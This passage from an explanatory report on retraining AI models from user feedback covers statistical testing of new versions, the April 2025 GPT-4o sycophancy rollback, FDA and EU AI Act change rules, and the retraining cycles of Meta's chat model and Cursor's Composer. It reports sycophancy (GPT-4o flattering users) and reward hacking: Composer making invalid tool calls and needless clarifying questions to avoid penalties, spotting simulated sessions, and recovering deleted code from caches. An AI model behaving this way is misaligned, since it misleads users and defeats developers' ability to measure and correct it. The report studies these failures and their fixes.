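Judging both versions on the same questions takes far fewer. With separate samples, one version may look worse because it happened to get harder questions. With the same questions, this source of chance disappears, and only questions where the verdicts differ affect the comparison. Suppose the new version fixes errors on 1% of all questions and makes new errors on 0.5%. The shop then needs about:

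n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.005) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700 questions

Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed more when their errors overlap more, and not at all if their errors are unrelated. If the new version fixed 1.5% of answers and broke 1%, the net improvement would still be 0.5 percentage points, but the test would need 7,800 questions. A version trained a little further is probably easier to compare with the current one than a version retrained from the base model, which is likely to change more answers.

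This table assumes that the new version makes new errors on 0.5% of questions in every case:

| Change in error rate | Separate questions, per version | Same questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4% to 3.5% | 22,600 | 4,700 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 | 1,600 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,100 | 600 |

The middle row is what the shop expects from its 50-day cycle if the decline is steady. The shop already has verdicts on the current version from the audit, so the test needs only 1,600 new ones. They would cost about €530, within the €800 the shop allows for testing and approval.

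If the shop retrained every ten days, it could expect each cycle to lower the error rate by only 0.2 points. Detecting that drop would take about 23,500 questions, and the shop audits only 2,000 in ten days. It could still compare the latest version with one from five cycles earlier, using recent questions for both. This comparison could show that the five cycles together had helped, but not which of them did.

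All these numbers apply only if the verdicts are careful. With the shop's ordinary reviewers, who miss some errors and flag some correct answers, the improvement from 4% to 3.5% would lower the flag rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. Detecting that drop with separate samples would take about 136,000 answers per version.

If the shop doesn't need proof of an improvement to release a version, it can run a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the test would need about 1,200 questions if the two versions are equally good and their verdicts differ on 1.5% of questions. But a version that is half a point worse could pass, and the one after it could pass despite being another half point worse. The shop should therefore also compare each new version with an older one that it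 keeps unchanged for several cycles.

### Live trials and rollback

After these tests, the shop can release the new version to a small share of customers. This trial can reveal crashes, slow answers and failed connections to the order system, which tests on logged questions may miss. It also limits the harm from a faulty version. If a version would add 250 errors a day on all traffic, releasing it to 5% of customers for ten days would add 125 errors instead of 2,500.

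A small release doesn't make ordinary errors much easier to detect. Distinguishing an error rate of 6.5% from 4% takes about 1,250 judged answers from each version, or about twelve days of the shop's audits. The shop should therefore delay the full release until it has that many judged answers, even if the first few days look fine.

In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, the shop assigns customers to the two versions at random and runs both at the same time. If it instead compared the weeks before and after a release, it could mistake the effect of a sale or a new returns rule for the effect of the new version. Each customer should stay with one version, because the answers customers get affect what they ask later.

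Such a trial shows how customers react, such as whether they repeat the question or ask for a person. Its ratings are a poor way to detect small changes in accuracy. If customers give a thumbs-down to 5% of wrong answers, reducing the error rate from 4% to 3.5% lowers thumbs-down ratings from 0.2% to 0.175% of all answers. Detecting this would take about 470,000 answers per version, or 94 days with half the traffic on each. Meta's user trials last seven days, which would be far too short for the shop to detect this change.

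Before release, the shop should decide which results will make it go back to the old version. It also needs to keep that version's prompt and settings, because the old weights may behave differently with a new prompt. After a rollback, the log still contains the failed version's answers and ratings. Engineers should exclude them from the next training set until they understand the failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

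On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Engineers often test many small changes separately before combining them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

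OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new thumbs reward probably made the problem worse. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. It gave no results from training without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the increase in sycophancy that reward caused.

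The update had mostly done well in offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. A small A/B test also seemed to show that users liked the new version. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, but also covered questions about topics such as suicide and health.

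Expert testers, who spend time talking freely with each new model, were less comfortable. Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the update because of the positive results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

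A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings and the trial counted them as a sign of success, so flattery could improve both the training reward and the trial results. The offline tests could have provided an independent check, but they didn't measure sycophancy well enough. The only remaining check was the testers' impressions, and OpenAI had no rule for blocking a release based on them when the metrics looked good.

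Staff watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. They still needed to return to the previous version, which they began doing on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, change its training methods and prompts, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The second account, published on 2 May, concentrated on the release process:

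- Problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality would be able to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, and expert testers' impressions would count for more.
- Some updates would have an extra trial with users who had volunteered.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

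The first promise matters most, because more tests would not help if good user ratings could still override them. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy in September 2026, partly by using the contractor ratings that Cox described.

### Medical devices in the United States

A company that sells an AI medical device may need the regulator's permission to change it, even after the new version passes its tests. In the United States, the company can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

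FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for such a plan: a description of the planned changes, a method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) gives more detail. The changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use. The plan should state what triggers retraining, which parts of the model may change, how often updates may happen and whether they apply everywhere or only at some sites. It should also set the acceptance criteria in advance, keep test data separate, limit overfitting and check that other functions don't get worse.

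These recommendations cover most of the release gate and make the trigger rule part of the FDA's review. A company whose plan allows retraining every six months can't assume that a rise in errors permits it to retrain weekly.

StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, describes an example from the FDA's guidance in which intensive care software raises an alarm when a patient may be becoming unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set non-inferiority margin. The manufacturer will presumably need a new submission if it wants a change outside the plan or can't follow the agreed method.

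Checking that margin could take a lot of data. Suppose both versions catch 95% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. Testing them on separate recordings would take about 1,900 real emergencies per version, and more hours of normal readings wouldn't reduce that number. Testing both on the same recordings would usually take fewer emergencies.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

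The EU's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering customers' questions about returns, so these rules wouldn't normally apply to the shop's assistant.

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the Act's requirements for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a recruitment system that learns from which applicants a company hired may never learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done. The article also requires protection, where appropriate, against deliberate manipulation of training data, which could include users giving false feedback.

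A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses on the Act's list, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan.

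It isn't entirely clear whether a component that engineers retrain every few months "continues to learn". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes systems that do as adapting automatically, which fits continuous learning better than separate retraining cycles. The distinction may matter little for the conformity assessment, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes. It matters more for the duty on feedback loops, since separate cycles can create the same loops as continuous learning.

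Schnurr treats routine retraining as an unclear case. In one example, a company regularly retrains its recruitment system on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts between demographic groups. The kind of data and the purpose haven't changed, but the effect on applicants may have. Schnurr notes that a provider can reduce the need for later assessments by describing a wide range of changes in the first one. But a wide plan is useful only if the provider has tested the limits the plan sets. The paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in clear and manageable rules for updates.

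The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have separate rules for such tests. Schnurr finds it unclear how to distinguish the two kinds of testing when a provider tests an update on some of an existing system's users. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendment left the rules on feedback loops and planned changes as they were, but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment postponed providers' duty to put their systems through the assessment described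 in Article 43, but not Article 43 itself.

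## How often two production systems retrain, and what went wrong

Meta released a new version of its social chat model about once a month, and Cursor has released new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours. Both companies have described their feedback cycles in unusual detail, including some failures, but outsiders don't have the data to check these accounts.

### Meta's monthly cycle

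Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024, then released eight more between 19 August 2024 and 25 March 2025. The gaps between those eight releases averaged 31 days and lengthened from about three weeks to almost six.

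The traffic is far too large to use in full, so each cycle starts with a sample. Meta removes conversations that fail its privacy and safety filters, groups the rest by meaning and drops near-duplicates. It then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample comes from the start of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%. Meta also balances languages, regions, conversation lengths and users' purposes.

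Trained annotators then choose the more engaging of two replies, answer questions about quality and rewrite poor replies. Some work from logged conversations, while others chat with a character and judge each reply. They always check for needless refusals and stock phrases. Meta discards pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer replies just because they are long or have many emojis.

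Meta trains the reward model mainly on these choices. For each sampled prompt, it generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold. It then fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers and other data. It makes urgent fixes with a small round of DPO and finishes with reinforcement learning.

### Eight trials with users

Meta tests each new version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of traffic and comparing it with the current version on another 10%. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the product. Depth is how active users are if they engage at all, for example how many messages they send. The table also gives the reward model's win rate, which is how often it rates the new version's answer above the old one's. Meta calculates this separately for prompts from user traffic and from internal testers.

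| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 19 Aug 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 11 Sep 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 30 Sep 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 25 Oct 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 25 Nov 2024 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
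| 13 | 5 Jan 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 14 Feb 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 25 Mar 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions gained in both breadth and depth, although Meta reports seven. Seven gained on each measure, but not the same seven, since version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. For four of the six (10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were larger than the margin of error.

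The trials compare whole releases, so they don't isolate the effect of retraining on new feedback. Version 9 introduced images on request, and Meta credits them with that version's entire 1.7% gain in breadth. Meta says the main reason for version 10's gain was images that the model sends unprompted. A team that adds a feature and retrains in the same release needs a third group of users, who get the feature with a model trained on the old data, to find out which change helped.

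### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, yet users who chatted with it did so 2.9% less than those with the previous version. On internal traffic its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model scored the old answers higher more often. Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. Both win rates come from offline tests, so the gap between them could have served as a warning before the trial.

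Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and that a large gap between the two kinds of traffic should count as a warning sign. This is sensible because a version that beats its predecessor by an unusual margin may only have learned to score well with the judge.

The exact figure of 65% has less support. Version 11 was above it and did very well. Meta had adopted the limit before version 14 and reports that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on the first reward model and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. A second reward model, which compares the two answers side by side, put version 14 at 64.0%. Applying the limit strictly to the first reward model would have blocked two of the three versions with double-digit gains in depth.

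The gap between the two win rates identifies the failure better, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But a rule based on one failure in eight releases could easily be wrong, so a team would do better to investigate when either sign appears than to block the release automatically.

Meta also blames version 12's heavy use of emojis, which it reduced in later versions by changing the annotation guidelines and training data. Its own figures don't fit this explanation well, because emojis appeared in 16.7% of version 12's answers, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

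### Fresh prompts and old habits

To test whether recent data matters, Meta trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a user trial, training on the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The model wrote new answers in both runs, so the difference came from the conversations leading up to them. This is the paper's best evidence for short cycles, though Meta doesn't report how old the older prompts were.

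Those conversations contain the earlier model's own replies, and a language model tends to continue in the style of its prompt. Meta tested this by removing all emojis from the reward model's input, so that they couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta now also removes repeated phrases and broken formatting from the training prompts, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

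Meta also had a problem with how it chose prompts. It wanted difficult ones and at first looked for those with low average reward scores, but long conversations score lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Role-play and romantic prompts ended up over-represented by a factor of four. Meta now generates several answers to each prompt and picks the prompts whose answers vary most in score.

### A reward model that is soon out of date

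Meta trained a new reward model after each batch of annotations and tested it on every batch, including later ones. The table shows the share of logged pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotators; random guessing would agree on 50%.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
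| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points on the next batch, less than four weeks later, and then got no worse. This looks more like a judge that works only on the kind of data it was trained on than like gradual ageing. On pairs from annotators' own chats with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, about chance.

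Adding new batches didn't reduce accuracy on old ones, so Meta could keep adding data, but each batch improved accuracy mainly on its own examples. A team in the same position has to pay for new human verdicts in every cycle, for both the judge and the component, and should include them in the cost of retraining.

### When reviewers disagree

Meta also tested how much agreement between annotators matters. Three people independently judged each preference pair. Meta then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all the verdicts including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen verdict per pair.

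| Training data | Accuracy on unanimous pairs | Accuracy on single verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None of these pairs | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All verdicts | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random verdict per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

One verdict per pair was enough for training, because the mistakes largely cancelled out over many examples, but testing needed more than one. A team that tested only on single verdicts would have concluded that the training had done almost nothing, when it had added about four points on the pairs where people agreed.

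If the invented shop can afford a second and third reviewer for only some answers, this suggests using them for the test set. The shop's case differs, though, because Meta's annotators were judging which answer was more engaging, a matter of taste. Meta warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

### What engagement leaves unmeasured

Meta's target was engagement. Its trials count more days and more messages as success, whether the person enjoyed the conversation, felt lonely or meant to stop an hour earlier. Meta describes the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and well-being, but it reports no measure of well-being or of whether the characters told users the truth. A seven-day trial is also too short to show what months of heavier use do to someone.

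Some of Meta's other measures improved. Characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of test replies for version 2 and 5.8% for version 8, as scored by a model judge. Other skills declined, even though Meta mixed general training data into every version to protect them. The score on a hard mathematics test fell from 68.0% for Llama to 50.5% for version 7, then rose to 58.7% by version 14. On a test of short programs, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6% and then to 55.8%. Few people ask a social character for code, so this decline probably did Meta little harm, but Meta could not have detected it from engagement figures alone.

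### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes an AI code editor, now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

The company first tried live retraining on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then:

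expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took only 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

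Composer is a larger model that edits files and runs commands to complete a whole task. Jackson and colleagues describe a retraining cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

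Cursor hasn't published the full reward. Part of it depends on Composer's edits, and the user trials measured whether those edits stayed in the code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied reply. Most users react within an hour of an edit, which makes such a short cycle possible.

Cursor wants data this fresh because the rewards are noisy even with on-policy data, and it expects older data to make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Live data also comes from real users, whereas Composer learns mainly in simulated coding sessions, where engineers can copy the computer quite well but not the person using it. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that a session is simulated and then use tricks to raise its reward.

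In trials of Composer 1.5, live retraining produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---:|
| Edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The results are encouraging but hard to judge, because Cursor doesn't report margins of error, the number of users or the length of the trial. The measures may also overlap with the training reward, as thumbs ratings did in the GPT-4o update. An edit that stays in the code is still better evidence than a thumbs-up, because programmers can test the edit.

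Most of Composer's progress seems to come from outside the live retraining cycle, which looks more like a way to adjust a model between major versions. On CursorBench, the company's own set of coding tasks, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes Composer 2's results to further training on code and to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

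### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer works by making tool calls, which are instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never led to a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward that a proper attempt usually led to. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

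The second loophole let Composer avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and without a change the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward function to keep the editing rate stable. It hasn't published the new formula.

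In both cases Composer had a way to avoid being scored, and the shop's assistant could have one too. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and a question to the customer counts as zero. An answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so asking a question scores better. The assistant should ask where the customer bought the coat. But if it is still only 70% sure after the reply, asking again scores better than answering, however many questions it has already asked. Subtracting 0.25 points for each question would remove the reason to keep asking when the replies don't help.

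Meta's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. Neither company's signal correctly measured the value of a question, which depends on whether it leads to a better answer.

### Cursor's later reports

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes more habits that appeared in simulated training. The model began to write long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes used no tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for such behaviour and adds rewards or penalties when it appears, including a penalty for creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. These tests would help catch a repeat of the second loophole or an overcorrection.

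Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise way to correct a bad tool call. One mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as it does with it. This resembles the double scoring that Kleine Buening and colleagues used with customers' replies, but Cursor writes the hint itself, so a mistaken user can't mislead the model.

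Composer 2.5, the better model, also found more elaborate shortcuts. In one kind of exercise, Cursor deletes a feature from a program and asks the model to rebuild it. The model once recovered a deleted function's description from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools. The report doesn't mention live retraining, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continued with this model.

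### The two cycles compared

| | Meta's social chat model | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Time between versions | 19 to 41 days | As little as five hours |
| Delay of feedback | Minutes for users' reactions, longer for annotators' choices | Usually under an hour |
| Data in each cycle | An annotated sample from millions of interactions | Billions of tokens |
| Main judge | Trained annotators, through a reward model | Users, through their reactions |
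| Checks before full release | Offline tests, safety review and a seven-day trial | Automated tests, including CursorBench |
| Target | Engagement | Edits that users keep and are satisfied with |

Cursor can retrain faster mainly because its users judge the output. If the shop retrained every five hours, as Cursor does, its reviewers would find only about 14 errors in each cycle. The customer with the sale coat would still be happy with the false promise of a refund when the cycle ended, because the branch wouldn't refuse it until two days and nine versions later. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours to judge a finished result, though each judgement should be clearer.

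Meta's slower cycle leaves time to test each version on users for a week. Cursor could release 33 versions in that time, so a week-long trial can't approve each one before the next is due. Cursor has to rely on its automated tests to stop bad versions, and they are best at catching sudden failures. If each version made 0.1% fewer useful edits than the last, no single comparison would detect it, but the loss would exceed 3% by the end of the week. Cursor therefore also needs to watch trends across many versions, which is how it caught the falling editing rate. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes combining offline tests with checks on live use.

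Cursor's release test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' real sessions rather than public code, so the model is unlikely to have seen the solutions. The company regularly replaces these tasks with harder ones. But its engineers are probably not typical users, so a version of the model could get worse for beginners without lowering the score.

Neither company has shown that its interval is the right one. They don't report the two inputs to the interval formula, which are what a cycle costs and how quickly a version would decline without retraining. Meta's test of recent prompts supports using fresh data, but it doesn't show whether retraining every month is better than every two months. To find out, a company would have to keep some users on a slower schedule for several cycles and compare the results, and neither has published such a trial.

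## What many cycles do when the judge makes mistakes

When a component trains on a wrong answer that its judge accepted, it becomes more likely to give that answer again, and the next cycle may collect more copies of it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) measured how this develops in 127 simulated runs, some lasting a year, in which a small language model retrained every night.

### A new version every morning

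The models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts to accept. Each night, training updated an adapter on examples from that day's accepted attempts and recent earlier ones. The new adapter went into service the next morning without a release gate. Kongsilp regularly tested the models on held-out tasks but never used the scores to hold back a bad version.

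Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, searches, opens product pages and buys something. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchase matches the request. The other benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company.

The early WebShop tests used a simple simulated user that stayed silent 20% of the time and otherwise reacted with a fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. Later tests used a more realistic simulated user, with another language model writing its words. This user could praise, complain, settle for the product, move on to the next request or politely give up.

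Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge. The table gives average scores after 14 days with the plain user. The feedback reader's score comes from a separate test.

| Judge | How it decides | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---:|
| True outcome | Accepts purchases that score at least half marks | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Knows which kind of reaction the user chose, so never misreads one | 42 |
| Self | The model reviews its own attempt | 27 |
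| Self, with the user's words | The same, but it also sees the reaction | 23 |
| Feedback reader, version 1 | A separate model reads only the request and the reaction | 40 |
| No training | None | 14 |

### A year of self-judging

With the true outcome as judge, the score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. One of these runs lasted a year and ended at 61.

Self-judging worked almost as well at first. The runs without the user's words averaged 55 on day 7, but had lost half of that a week later. In five separate year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including a falling learning rate and freezing older adapters to protect what they had learned. All four still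 declined, from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14.

Besides wrong examples, extra preference pairs may account for part of the gap. With every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at WebShop tasks the judge had marked as failed, and successful second tries became preference pairs for DPO. Nobody ran the true-outcome judge with these extra pairs.

The stated verdict accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, all of them successes, yet three of its five runs still reached 54 to 61. So few examples were enough because the skill was simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%, but the average score of its purchases fell from 67 to 63. It had learned to finish a purchase but not to choose better products. A few examples of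 pressing the "Buy Now" button can teach that skill, and a few examples of not pressing it can undo it. A support assistant's knowledge of dozens of return rules would probably improve and degrade more slowly.

### Polite failures

The feedback reader is a second small model that takes the user's request, next move and words as input and outputs yes, no or unclear. It is never shown what the first model did, and its weights stay fixed, so training can't make it more lenient. Version 1 accepted at most seven attempts per run, and four of its five runs were at 34 to 59 on day 14.

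Version 2 of the reader learned from 47,800 reactions labelled by a larger model and was tested with the realistic user. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered, because each had trained on one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up. In one of these, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this conversation the top score with 92% confidence.

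A collapsed run is unlikely to recover. When the model bought nothing, the user gave up about half the time, or around 15 times a day. In a later test, version 2 misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes. At that rate, a collapsed run would accept about two more failures every day and almost no successes. Failed attempts made up 96% to 100% of what these three runs learned from.

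The training method made each failure more damaging because it counted every step of an attempt as a separate example. An attempt that bought nothing lasted 15 steps, compared with three or four for a typical success, so one failure weighed about as much as four successes. When Kongsilp repeated the test with equal weight for every attempt and no training until five new examples had accumulated, two of five runs still collapsed.

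### Abstaining when the verdict is unclear

Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it is, the reader then decides whether the verdict was good or bad. Silence, sarcasm, settling for the result, thanks for the effort and moving on without comment don't count as clear verdicts, and the model learns nothing from them.

On recorded reactions, version 3 misclassified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success. It also missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70% for version 2. These results probably overstate its accuracy, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafers case. A larger model wouldn't necessarily do better. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data mistook about half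 of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval, although it had written them itself.

Four of the five runs with version 3 were at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the true-outcome runs. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of their examples were failures.

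Kongsilp does not establish what caused the fade. These runs accepted about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true outcome, because the reader recognised only 10% to 13% of the successes. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the fade, because runs with version 1 kept their gains with even fewer examples. But those runs ended on day 14, when the runs with version 3 were also still doing well.

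Repetition is one possible explanation. Each night's training drew on the 150 most recent examples and stopped after at most 40 steps of four examples. With a tenth as many new examples and a similar amount of training, the model would have seen each one roughly ten times as often. Sheikh found that a skill learned from a few often-repeated texts was easier to lose later. Nobody has yet tried a run that uses the true outcome but accepts only two attempts a day, which would help separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of the reader's mistakes.

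### Customers who can't see the result

In τ²-bench, the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Kongsilp ran version 3 and the true outcome as judges for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of judge and model size. The models practised on airline and retail tasks, but never on telecom. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before and after:

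| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 23 → 13 |
| 1.7B, feedback reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 23 → 4 |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 21 → 13 |
| 0.6B, feedback reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 21 → 15 |

The reader interpreted the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Customers had no way of knowing that the model had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule, so they sincerely thanked it.

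On airline tasks, a customer's thanks was even a sign of failure. Before any training, the reader accepted 30% of failed airline conversations and only 6% of successful ones. In some of these tasks the right answer is to refuse the request, so the customer has little reason to say thanks. The invented shop has the same problem with the sale coat. Suppose the assistant falsely promises a refund to 80 customers and correctly offers an exchange to 20. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second clearly thank it, the reader accepts 40 wrong answers and two right ones.

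Correct examples also caused problems when most came from one subject. The true-outcome runs trained only on successes, but about three quarters of those were airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. Telecom scores fell in all six of these runs. Each subject had only 20 to 40 test tasks, so changes of less than ten points could be chance, and there was no untrained run for comparison. The telecom decline still looks real, and an audit limited to the practised subjects would miss this kind of forgetting.

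### Testing the main claim

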